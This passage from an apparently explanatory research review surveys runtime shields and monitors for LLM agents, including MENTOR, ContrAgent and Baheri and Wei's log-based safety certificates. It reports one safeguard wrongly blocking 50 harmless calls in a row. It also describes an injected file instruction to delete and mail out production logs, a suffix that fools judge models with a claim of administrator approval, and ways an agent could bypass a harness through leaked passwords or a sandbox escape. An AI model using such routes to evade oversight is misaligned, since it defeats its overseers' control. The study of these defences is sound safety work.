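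The program then turns the formulas into a game. The agent chooses calls, and the environment determines their results, such as the distance or whether a booking succeeds. For each of the agent's positions, a strategy template marks two sets of calls. Unsafe calls break a rule at once or make a later violation unavoidable. Progressing calls bring the agent closer to fulfilling an open duty, such as the booking the user asked for. The agent may choose any call that is not unsafe, but the shield reminds it of its open duties. Ending the task also counts as a call, and it is unsafe while a duty is open.

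A user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason. The run goes as follows:

| Proposed call | Response of the shield |
|---|---|
| Book a train | blocks it and suggests checking the distance |
| Book a flight | blocks it for the same reason |
| Check the distance | allows it; the result is 700 km |
| Book a business-class flight | blocks it and suggests economy class |
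| Book an economy flight | allows it; the confirmed booking fulfils the duty |

The shield can deliver its advice as text in the tool's reply. If it has access to the model's next-token probabilities, it can also set the probability of tokens that lead only to unsafe calls to zero and raise the probability of tokens that lead to progressing calls. Changing the probabilities helps with models that don't follow written advice. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to check which foods were in stock before giving one to a patient. Despite the written advice, it kept trying to give the patient milk, and the patient went untreated. When the shield changed the token probabilities, the model checked the stock, found cheese and gave it to the patient.

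Anand and colleagues treat a call as safe if at least one compliant way to finish the task remains after it. This is similar to the nonblocking condition, because finishing may depend on favourable results. If an airline rejected every booking, the duty would remain unfulfilled whatever the agent did. On one benchmark, the shield did not guarantee that the agent fulfilled every duty, because after 25 calls it no longer prevented the agent from ending the task.

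### How often the agents followed the manual

The researchers compared their shield with three other safeguards. AgentSpec applies rules that people write in a special language. Progent uses a language model to write and update limits on tool calls, which a program then enforces. DynaGuard asks a language model to judge each call. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B, a small open model, completed a task correctly in a single run:

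| Tasks | No shield | AgentSpec | Progent | DynaGuard | MENTOR, advice as text | MENTOR, changed token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations, such as installing software | 62% | 71% | 66% | 34% | 80% | 70% |
| Treating patients and related tasks | 48% | 54% | 45% | 47% | 78% | 68% |
| Retail | 31% | 47% | 33% | 31% | 53% | 57% |
| Airline | 46% | 51% | 45% | 37% | 75% | 70% |

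With MENTOR's written advice, Qwen3-8B outperformed two commercial models without a shield, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, in all four areas. MENTOR did not always outperform the other safeguards, however. Qwen3.6-27B, a larger open model, completed 84% of the operations tasks with AgentSpec and 79% with MENTOR's written advice. The same researchers also created the benchmark, MANTRA, and generated AgentSpec's rules with their own translation program.

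The gains were larger on AgentOrca, a benchmark created by other researchers. Anand and colleagues measured the share of its banking tasks that an agent completed in all five attempts. Written advice raised this share from 37% to 80% for Qwen3-8B, from zero to 76% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 82% to 90% for Qwen3.6-27B, which already followed the rules well.

A third benchmark, SOP-Bench, turned out to be unreliable because its scoring program did not check the details of tool calls. In 68% of the patient-registration runs that the program counted as successes for the unshielded Qwen3-8B, the agent had entered information that did not match what it had looked up.

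The other safeguards often left the agent stuck. In a task whose rules allowed only economy class, AgentSpec blocked a business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs but did not suggest an alternative, and 5 runs ended without any booking. Progent let the request through because its rules checked only that the class was economy, business or first. In another task, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless searches, on the mistaken grounds that the manual required user confirmation first.

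### Checking rules without looking ahead

Rule enforcers can take past steps into account and still miss a danger that lies ahead. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, one of the more expressive systems. Each contract pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee about the agent. For example, if a policy service supplies valid authorisations, the agent must issue refunds only within the authorised limit. A program compiles each contract into an automaton, which can check calls as the agent makes them or assess a recorded run afterwards. Separating the assumption from the guarantee shows whether the agent broke the guarantee or the environment failed to meet the assumption.

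ContrAgent blocks an event only if the event would make a violation permanent, meaning that no continuation could satisfy the contract. Suppose a contract for the one-phase release process forbids software from going live during a freeze. ContrAgent would let the rollout start, because it may finish before any incident. If an incident followed, the contract could still hold as long as the rollout did not finish. The violation would become permanent only when the infrastructure completed the rollout, and by then ContrAgent would have no call left to block.

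AgentSpec, Progent or ContrAgent could enforce a rule that forbids one-phase rollouts, but someone would first have to notice the problem and add the rule. Gu and Zhu's program finds the problem by working backwards from the forbidden markings. Unlike a rule enforcer, which needs only the rules, the program needs a model of everything the environment may do.

### Rules that no monitor can enforce

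Computer scientists have studied the limits of such monitors since long before language models. Schneider considered a monitor that sees each action as a program attempts it, doesn't know what will follow, and can only accept the action or stop the program. According to *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015), he showed that such a monitor can enforce every safety property and no others. The water tank's rules are safety properties.

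This result assumes that the monitor can prevent every action. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2013), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, dropped the assumption by distinguishing actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. They worked out exactly which rules remain enforceable, using a more general notion of safety property. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), which applies the theory to AI safeguards, names a condition on the shortest sequence of events that violates a rule. In practice, the monitor must be able to refuse the last event in that sequence:

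| Rule | What completes a violation | Enforceable as written? |
|---|---|---|
| No deployment without an approval | the agent's call to deploy | yes |
| Nothing goes live during a freeze (one phase) | the infrastructure finishing the rollout | no |
| Nothing goes live during a freeze (two phases) | the agent's call to publish | yes |
| Send nothing after the user revokes access | the agent's call to send | yes |
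| Answer every request within an hour | the passing of time | no |
| Follow every payment with a confirmation at some point | no single event | no |

In the one-phase process, a supervisor can still prevent releases during a freeze by not letting any rollout start, but this stricter rule also blocks rollouts that would have finished without an incident.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses the payment rule to show how irreversible actions limit what a monitor can enforce. A monitor could enforce the rule if it could hold back a payment until the confirmation arrived, but a filter that has to decide before each call can't do this. If the filter allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it interferes with an agent that would have confirmed. MENTOR can handle a version of this rule because its tasks are finite and it can prevent the agent from ending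 a task before the confirmation. The agent may still use up its calls without confirming.

### From the model to the running system

Gu and Zhu prove that a supervisor that is safe on the net also keeps the real system safe, provided that four assumptions hold. For each one, they describe how a system that violates it can fail:

- The marks are correct at the start. If the net begins with an approval that no person gave, the agent can use it.
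- The net follows every later step correctly. The interface might mistake a call that deletes the production database for one that deletes a test copy.
- The forbidden markings cover every unsafe situation. If the designer forgot to include leaked passwords, the supervisor will not prevent a leak.
- No consequential action or outside event bypasses the harness. An agent with access to a command line could contact the deployment service directly, and an incident that nobody reports to the harness would not stop a release.

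The second and third assumptions depend on people or programs translating the real rules correctly. MENTOR divides this work among three language models. One translates the manual, another writes sample runs and labels them as compliant or not, and a third settles disagreements. They revise the translation until it agrees with the samples or they reach the attempt limit. The translation can still be wrong if the models misread the same sentence in the same way. Results also depend on which model writes the rules. On the operations tasks, Qwen3-8B succeeded in all three attempts on 64% of tasks when Claude Opus 5 had written the rules, but on only 34% when Claude Sonnet had.

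While the agent is running, another language model turns free text into fixed labels, such as whether a reply gives a distance below 500 km. If it labels a 300 km trip as long, the shield permits a flight and every later check relies on the wrong label. On the tasks that included treating patients, the same agent succeeded in all three attempts on 80% of tasks when GPT-4.1 supplied the labels. With five open models not specially trained for labelling, the figure was between 2% and 7%, far worse than with no shield. A small model trained on GPT-4.1's labels reached 68%.

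Even a correct model of the workflow does not cover the contents of a permitted call. A reviewer may approve a patch without noticing a hidden backdoor, and a permitted email may contain a password. Gu and Zhu leave such cases to the validator and human review, but do not analyse how well these work. Ray points out that a program can check exactly whether payments have exceeded a limit, but that a rule against sending personal data needs a judge that can make mistakes. If the judge's information stays the same, there is a point beyond which adding or combining rules can reduce missed violations only by increasing false alarms, or the reverse.

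Events that bypass the harness are hard to rule out because some start elsewhere. The harness receives the results of its own calls and can ensure that approvals take effect only through its interface, but it relies on other systems to report incidents. If it observes an event that fits no transition, it stops admitting calls and alerts a person, but an event it never observes cannot trigger this response. Gu and Zhu suggest checking for a freeze before each release by querying the system that announces them. The release must then take effect before anything else can happen, or a freeze could begin between the answer and the release.

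Control over the agent's own actions depends on a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach, and on a trusted program that alone holds the passwords for the tools. If the agent finds a password in a file or a way out of the sandbox, it can bypass all four checks. The marks then no longer describe the real system, so the harness may also make wrong decisions about later calls that do pass through it.

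## A file-system agent certified from its logs

Gu and Zhu's harness needs a written model of the release process and guards against a rare incident as strictly as against a common one. Companies that run agents usually have logs of earlier runs, which record each tool call and its result. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, use such logs to estimate how likely each result is. They use these estimates to calculate an upper limit on the probability that an agent does something irreversible, such as deleting a production database, before its task ends. The limit applies to every agent behind the shield, so a company can replace its language model without repeating the calculation.

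### A transcript reduced to a few facts

An agent's transcript contains every prompt, call and reply so far, so it keeps growing. Baheri and Wei replace it with a state x, which consists of the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, called predicates, that an engineer chooses for the application. Their simulated file system uses four predicates: whether the agent is in the protected production directory, whether it has permission to write, whether it has confirmation for the change, and whether it has already issued a destructive call.

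The controllable input u is the type of tool call. The agent can read, write, delete, send, change permissions with chmod, or choose HALT, which ends the task and hands control to a person. The uncontrollable input is the result of the call.

The guarantee depends on four assumptions:

1. The facts are sufficient. Given the current facts and the call, nothing else in the transcript changes the probabilities of what happens next. This is called the Markov property.
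2. Harm is permanent. Once an irreversible act has happened, the run counts as unsafe whatever the agent does afterwards.
3. The agent can always stop safely. HALT works from every state where no harm has happened yet.
4. The environment treats all agents alike. The same call in the same state has the same probabilities whichever agent makes it.

The third assumption excludes systems such as the car driven by a language model, which keeps moving when nobody steers. The fourth assumption holds for a file system, which deletes a file no matter who gives the command. It might fail for a human reviewer who approves more requests from a persuasive model. A hidden instruction in a file does not violate the fourth assumption, because it changes what the agent proposes but not what the tools do.

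Separating the agent's choices from their results makes the certificate transferable. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also reduces an agent's runs to yes-or-no facts and counts how often one state follows another, but it does not separate the counts by action. In its household example, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off turned it on at the next step in 31 of 184 cases, or 17%. This figure depends on how that agent tends to act, so the monitor would need new data for another model.

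### Planning for the worst agent

If the probabilities P were known, a program could calculate the risk for the worst possible agent. The calculation is the one for the Pac-Man shield, with a maximum in place of the minimum:

Vₖ(x) = max over permitted u of Σ P(x′ | x, u) Vₖ₋₁(x′)

V stays at 1 in unsafe states and at 0 after HALT. The agent may now make the most dangerous permitted choice at every step. Baheri and Wei prove that no agent can do worse than this, even one that remembers the whole transcript or chooses at random. Their result covers language models, including those under attack.

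Baheri and Wei do not claim this part as new, since any shield that limits what an agent can execute covers all agents that obey it. The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, which they consider the closest earlier work, already combined this coverage with uncertain probabilities. It also admits every policy that respects the limit, which Baheri and Wei do not guarantee for their own shield. However, it draws a fixed number of samples for each state and action from a simulator, while the new method uses logs from an agent whose task determined which states it visited.

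### What the logs can support

Simply counting results in such logs can be misleading. Suppose a call succeeds half the time, and the agent repeats it until it succeeds once. Across many such runs, the per-run success rate averages 69%, because the agent always stops after a success.

To avoid this bias, the engineer fixes a number n₀ for each pair of state and call before looking at any data. The program uses the first n₀ results for that pair and discards the rest. If the logs contain fewer than n₀, the program treats every probability as possible. The engineer must also list the states each call could lead to. Listing too many only makes the result more cautious, but omitting one that can occur invalidates the guarantee.

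The program then surrounds each estimate with a confidence set, which contains all the probability distributions whose differences from the estimate add up to no more than

β = √( (2/n₀) ln( (2ᵏ − 2) R / δ ) )

Here k is the number of possible next states, R is the number of pairs, and δ is the accepted probability that at least one set misses the truth. With two possible next states, 200 pairs, a δ of 5% and 1,000 samples, the logarithm is ln 8,000, or 8.99, and β is about 0.134.

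β counts each shift in probability twice, once where it is added and once where it is removed, so at most half of β, 0.067, can move. If harm was on the engineer's list but none of the 1,000 logged calls caused it, the calculation still allows a 6.7% chance of harm. Four times as many samples would halve this. The formula makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it is crude for rare events. According to Baheri and Wei, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard method for counts of successes and failures. With 1,000 independent samples and no harm, the upper limit on the risk would be below 1%, even with the same allowance for 200 pairs.

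To find the bound, the program repeats the earlier calculation but also picks the worst distribution q in each confidence set C:

Vₖ(x) = max over permitted u of max over q in C(x, u) of Σ q(x′) Vₖ₋₁(x′)

The program finds the worst q by moving as much probability as the set allows from the safest outcomes to the most dangerous. Suppose a call led to a risky state in 10% of the logged cases, and the risk from that state is 50%. The plain estimate of the call's risk is 5%. After the program moves a probability of 0.067 to the risky state, the estimate is 8.4%.

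With δ set to 5%, the final certificate states with 95% confidence, based on the logs, that the probability of harm within T calls is at most the value of V_T at the starting state for every agent that executes only permitted calls. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that runtime monitors such as AgentSpec and ProbGuard guarantee safety for only one step or a short horizon. Baheri and Wei's certificate covers a whole task, although their tasks were only 16 and 10 calls long.

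### Removing calls until the risk fits the budget

A designer chooses a risk budget ε, and the program searches for a shield whose bound is at most ε. It starts by permitting every call. While the bound exceeds ε, the program takes the calls that the worst agent would use, recalculates the bound with each one removed in turn, and forbids one of them. It never forbids HALT, so a solution always exists, even if HALT is the only call left.

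Which call the program forbids matters because the quickest way to make a task safe is often to block its first step. The program therefore divides the reduction in risk by a number that is higher for calls that a goal-directed agent uses often. It also gives priority to removals that leave some route to the goal. The method is greedy, meaning it takes the best-looking step each time, and Baheri and Wei do not claim that it finds the least restrictive shield. Since the confidence sets do not depend on which calls the shield permits, the program can use the same logs to choose the shield and to certify it.

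### A grid where the true risk is known

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a 7 × 7 grid with a forbidden 3 × 3 block in the middle. The agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite corner within 16 moves, and each move slipped with probability 0.16. Without a shield, the worst agent was almost certain to enter the block.

With 12,000 logged episodes and a risk budget of 10%, the shield had a certified risk of at most 7.2%. The exact risk was 0.9%, and an adversary playing the worst permitted moves entered the block in 1.0% of 40,000 runs. The shield closed off the block and left a route around it.

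The certificate is a claim about random logs, so they repeated the whole procedure with 100 independent datasets at each of two sizes. The true risk stayed within both the certificate and the budget every time:

| Logged episodes | Average certified risk | Average true risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 7.6% | 0.2% |
| 12,000 | 7.4% | 0.8% |

The true risk rose with more data because the narrower confidence sets let the program forbid fewer moves. The gap between the two columns is due to the shield's caution. In the first test, the shield forbade 50.5% of the state-move pairs, but would have forbidden only 25.5% if it could also have used the samples it had to discard.

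### A danger missing from the logs

In the simulated file system, the agent has to get confirmation and then change a file in production. A read has a 50% chance of producing that confirmation, and 12% of calls misfire. The agent can cause harm in two ways: it can give itself write access to production before it has confirmation and then write or delete, or it can delete something elsewhere and then use send.

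The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a competent scripted agent that never did either. Baheri and Wei built five shields from them with a risk budget of 5% and let an adversary attack each one. These are averages over 200 repetitions:

| Shield | Certified risk | Harm by the adversary | Pairs of state and call forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the estimates as exact | 0.00 | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the agent that made the logs | 0.00 | 100% | 0% |
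| Forbids pairs seen fewer than 10 times | none | 0% | 80.2% |
| Uses Bayesian estimates | 0.00 | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei's method | 0.00 | 0% | 4.2% |

The shield that used the estimates as exact values gave the dangerous outcomes a probability of zero because they had never occurred in the logs. The robust shield was more cautious where data was missing and forbade 4 of the 96 pairs. The competent agent still succeeded in 99% of episodes with every shield.

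The robust shield could block these dangers only because an engineer had defined the harmful states and listed them among the possible results of the calls. The logs then only had to cover normal operation, which is an advantage because nobody had to delete databases to collect examples. But if the engineer had not realised that a deletion followed by a send could cause harm, the lack of data on that sequence would not have made the shield block it.

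### Seven agents behind one shield

Baheri and Wei then replaced the scripted agent with language models without rebuilding the shield. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each at temperature 0 (greedy decoding) and at temperature 1, where the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. With the scripted agent, this made seven controllers, each run for 150 episodes. In 39 of the 150 episodes, the first file the agent read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out.

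When a model proposed a forbidden call, the shield blocked it and asked again. After the fourth refusal in a row, it chose HALT. The results for five of the controllers were:

| Controller | Unsafe without / with shield | Successful without / with shield | Proposals blocked per 100 executed calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% / 0% | 99.3% / 99.3% | 0 |
| 1.5B, temperature 0 | 70.7% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 42.0 |
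| 3B, temperature 0 | 78.7% / 0% | 3.3% / 38.7% | 43.4 |
| 7B, temperature 0 | 20.7% / 0% | 55.3% / 55.3% | 6.5 |
| 7B, temperature 1 | 21.3% / 0% | 59.3% / 59.3% | 6.1 |

The 3B model usually changed its permissions before it had confirmation, which was a step toward harm. The shield blocked that call, so the model had to propose another. It then often got the confirmation it had skipped and completed the task, so its success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%. If the shield had chosen HALT at the first refusal, those episodes would have ended there. The 1.5B model at temperature 0 always started with the same forbidden call and never recovered. At temperature 0, the 7B model caused harm only when attacked, in 31 of its 39 attacked episodes. The shield blocked the 39 injected deletions and nothing else.

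None of the seven controllers caused harm in a total of 1,050 episodes, but this does not prove that the risk is zero. If the probability of harm in each episode were p, the probability of 1,050 safe episodes would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/1,050, or 0.29%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the same calculation when a trial finds no side effects. The 0.29% is an upper limit for the average of the seven controllers, and the limit for any one of them, with 150 episodes, is 3/150, or 2%. The scripted agent's episodes also provide little evidence about the shield's effect, because that agent caused no harm without it.

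Prompting the agent again can be riskier when the monitor does not check every call against a fixed list. Wang and colleagues found that in household tasks, ProbGuard reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% when it prompted the agent again and by 94% when it halted the agent, although halting left more tasks unfinished. With Baheri and Wei's shield, a new proposal must pass the same check as the first, so prompting again does not raise the certified risk.

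A filter changes how the agent behaves, and nobody can determine that change from logs recorded without the filter. Ray, whose work Baheri and Wei cite as concurrent, proves that two systems can produce identical logs without a filter but respond differently when one is added. After a refusal, one system may end safely while the other proposes a new violation. Ray tested this on AgentDojo, a set of tasks with prompt injection attacks. In 389 paired runs, a filter that relied on a 3-billion-parameter model prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 attacks succeeded only with it. Baheri and Wei's bound allows for such reactions because it covers every sequence of permitted calls, but it can't be used to estimate how many tasks an agent will finish.

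### Testing whether the facts are sufficient

All of this works only if the chosen facts capture what matters for the decision. If they left out confirmation, the state would look the same whether or not confirmation had been given, even though the right decision depends on it.

Baheri and Wei therefore check the logs for signs of a missing fact. For each pair of state and call with enough data, they compare the results that followed different previous states. If the current facts are sufficient, the previous state should make no difference beyond chance. They also measure the largest difference, on the same scale as β, and compare it with the differences that appear after they shuffle the labels of the previous states:

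| Facts used | Pairs tested | Pairs that failed | Largest difference | Difference expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 160 | 0 | 0.14 | up to 0.17 |
| File system, all four facts | 15 | 0 | 0.08 | up to 0.20 |
| File system, without confirmation | 7 | 4 | 0.18 | up to 0.16 |

The test caught the missing confirmation. But it can refute a set of facts, not confirm one. In the file system it had enough data to test only 15 pairs, and it cannot test calls that the logged agent never made. It also looks back only one state, so it may miss the effects of earlier events. Looking further back divides the data into smaller groups. When Baheri and Wei also took the previous call into account, two of the seven pairs failed instead of four, and no pair on the grid had enough data left to test.

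An engineer who adds a fact after a failed test should certify the new shield on fresh logs, because the proof assumes that the facts were fixed in advance. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) applies a similar principle to estimates of how reliably agents finish their tasks. It groups the steps of a run automatically, then tests whether predicting the next step requires only the latest step or also the one before it. The method worked on seven sets of controlled traces, but tests on raw runs from two agent benchmarks, SWE-bench and τ-bench, are still to come.

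If the facts are only approximately sufficient, the designer can declare an error η, the largest difference that the rest of the transcript could make. The bound then rises by at most Tη/2. For a task of T = 10 calls, an error of 0.01 can add 0.05, the entire risk budget of the file-system test. The statistical check is far too coarse to confirm an error that small, because chance alone produced differences of up to 0.20 in that test. An error of 0.20 could add 1 to the bound, which would make it meaningless.

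The increase may be smaller in practice. If the engineer's list of results shows no permitted sequence of calls that leads to harm, wider confidence sets add nothing. The file system's certified risk of 0.00 suggests that the shield had blocked every listed route to harm. In that case, the probabilities matter little, and safety depends on whether the facts and the list are correct.

### From tool names to real commands

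In the file-system test, the models replied with only the name of a tool, whereas a real agent also chooses file paths, contents and recipients. Baheri and Wei let the designer split a tool into several kinds of call, such as "delete in production" and "delete elsewhere". Each split creates more pairs that the logs must cover, and a pair with too little data may end up forbidden.

Other facts, such as whether an email contains personal data, have to be judged, often by a language model, and the judge can be wrong. Ray tested such models by adding a 16-token suffix to the text they judged, claiming an administrator's approval. For 8 of 11 models, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. If a shield relied on such a judgement, an attacker could make the recorded state look safer than the real one, and the certificate would not cover the result.

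Baheri and Wei built both test environments themselves, and the largest model they tested had 7 billion parameters. More capable models should not weaken the bound if all four assumptions hold and, as with Gu and Zhu's harness, no action bypasses the filter. *guardscope* (2026) lists several existing gateways that intercept calls between agents and their tools, where a company could install such a shield. The company would need a new certificate whenever it changed the tools, the permissions or the definition of harm. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no independent tests of the method or published replies to it.
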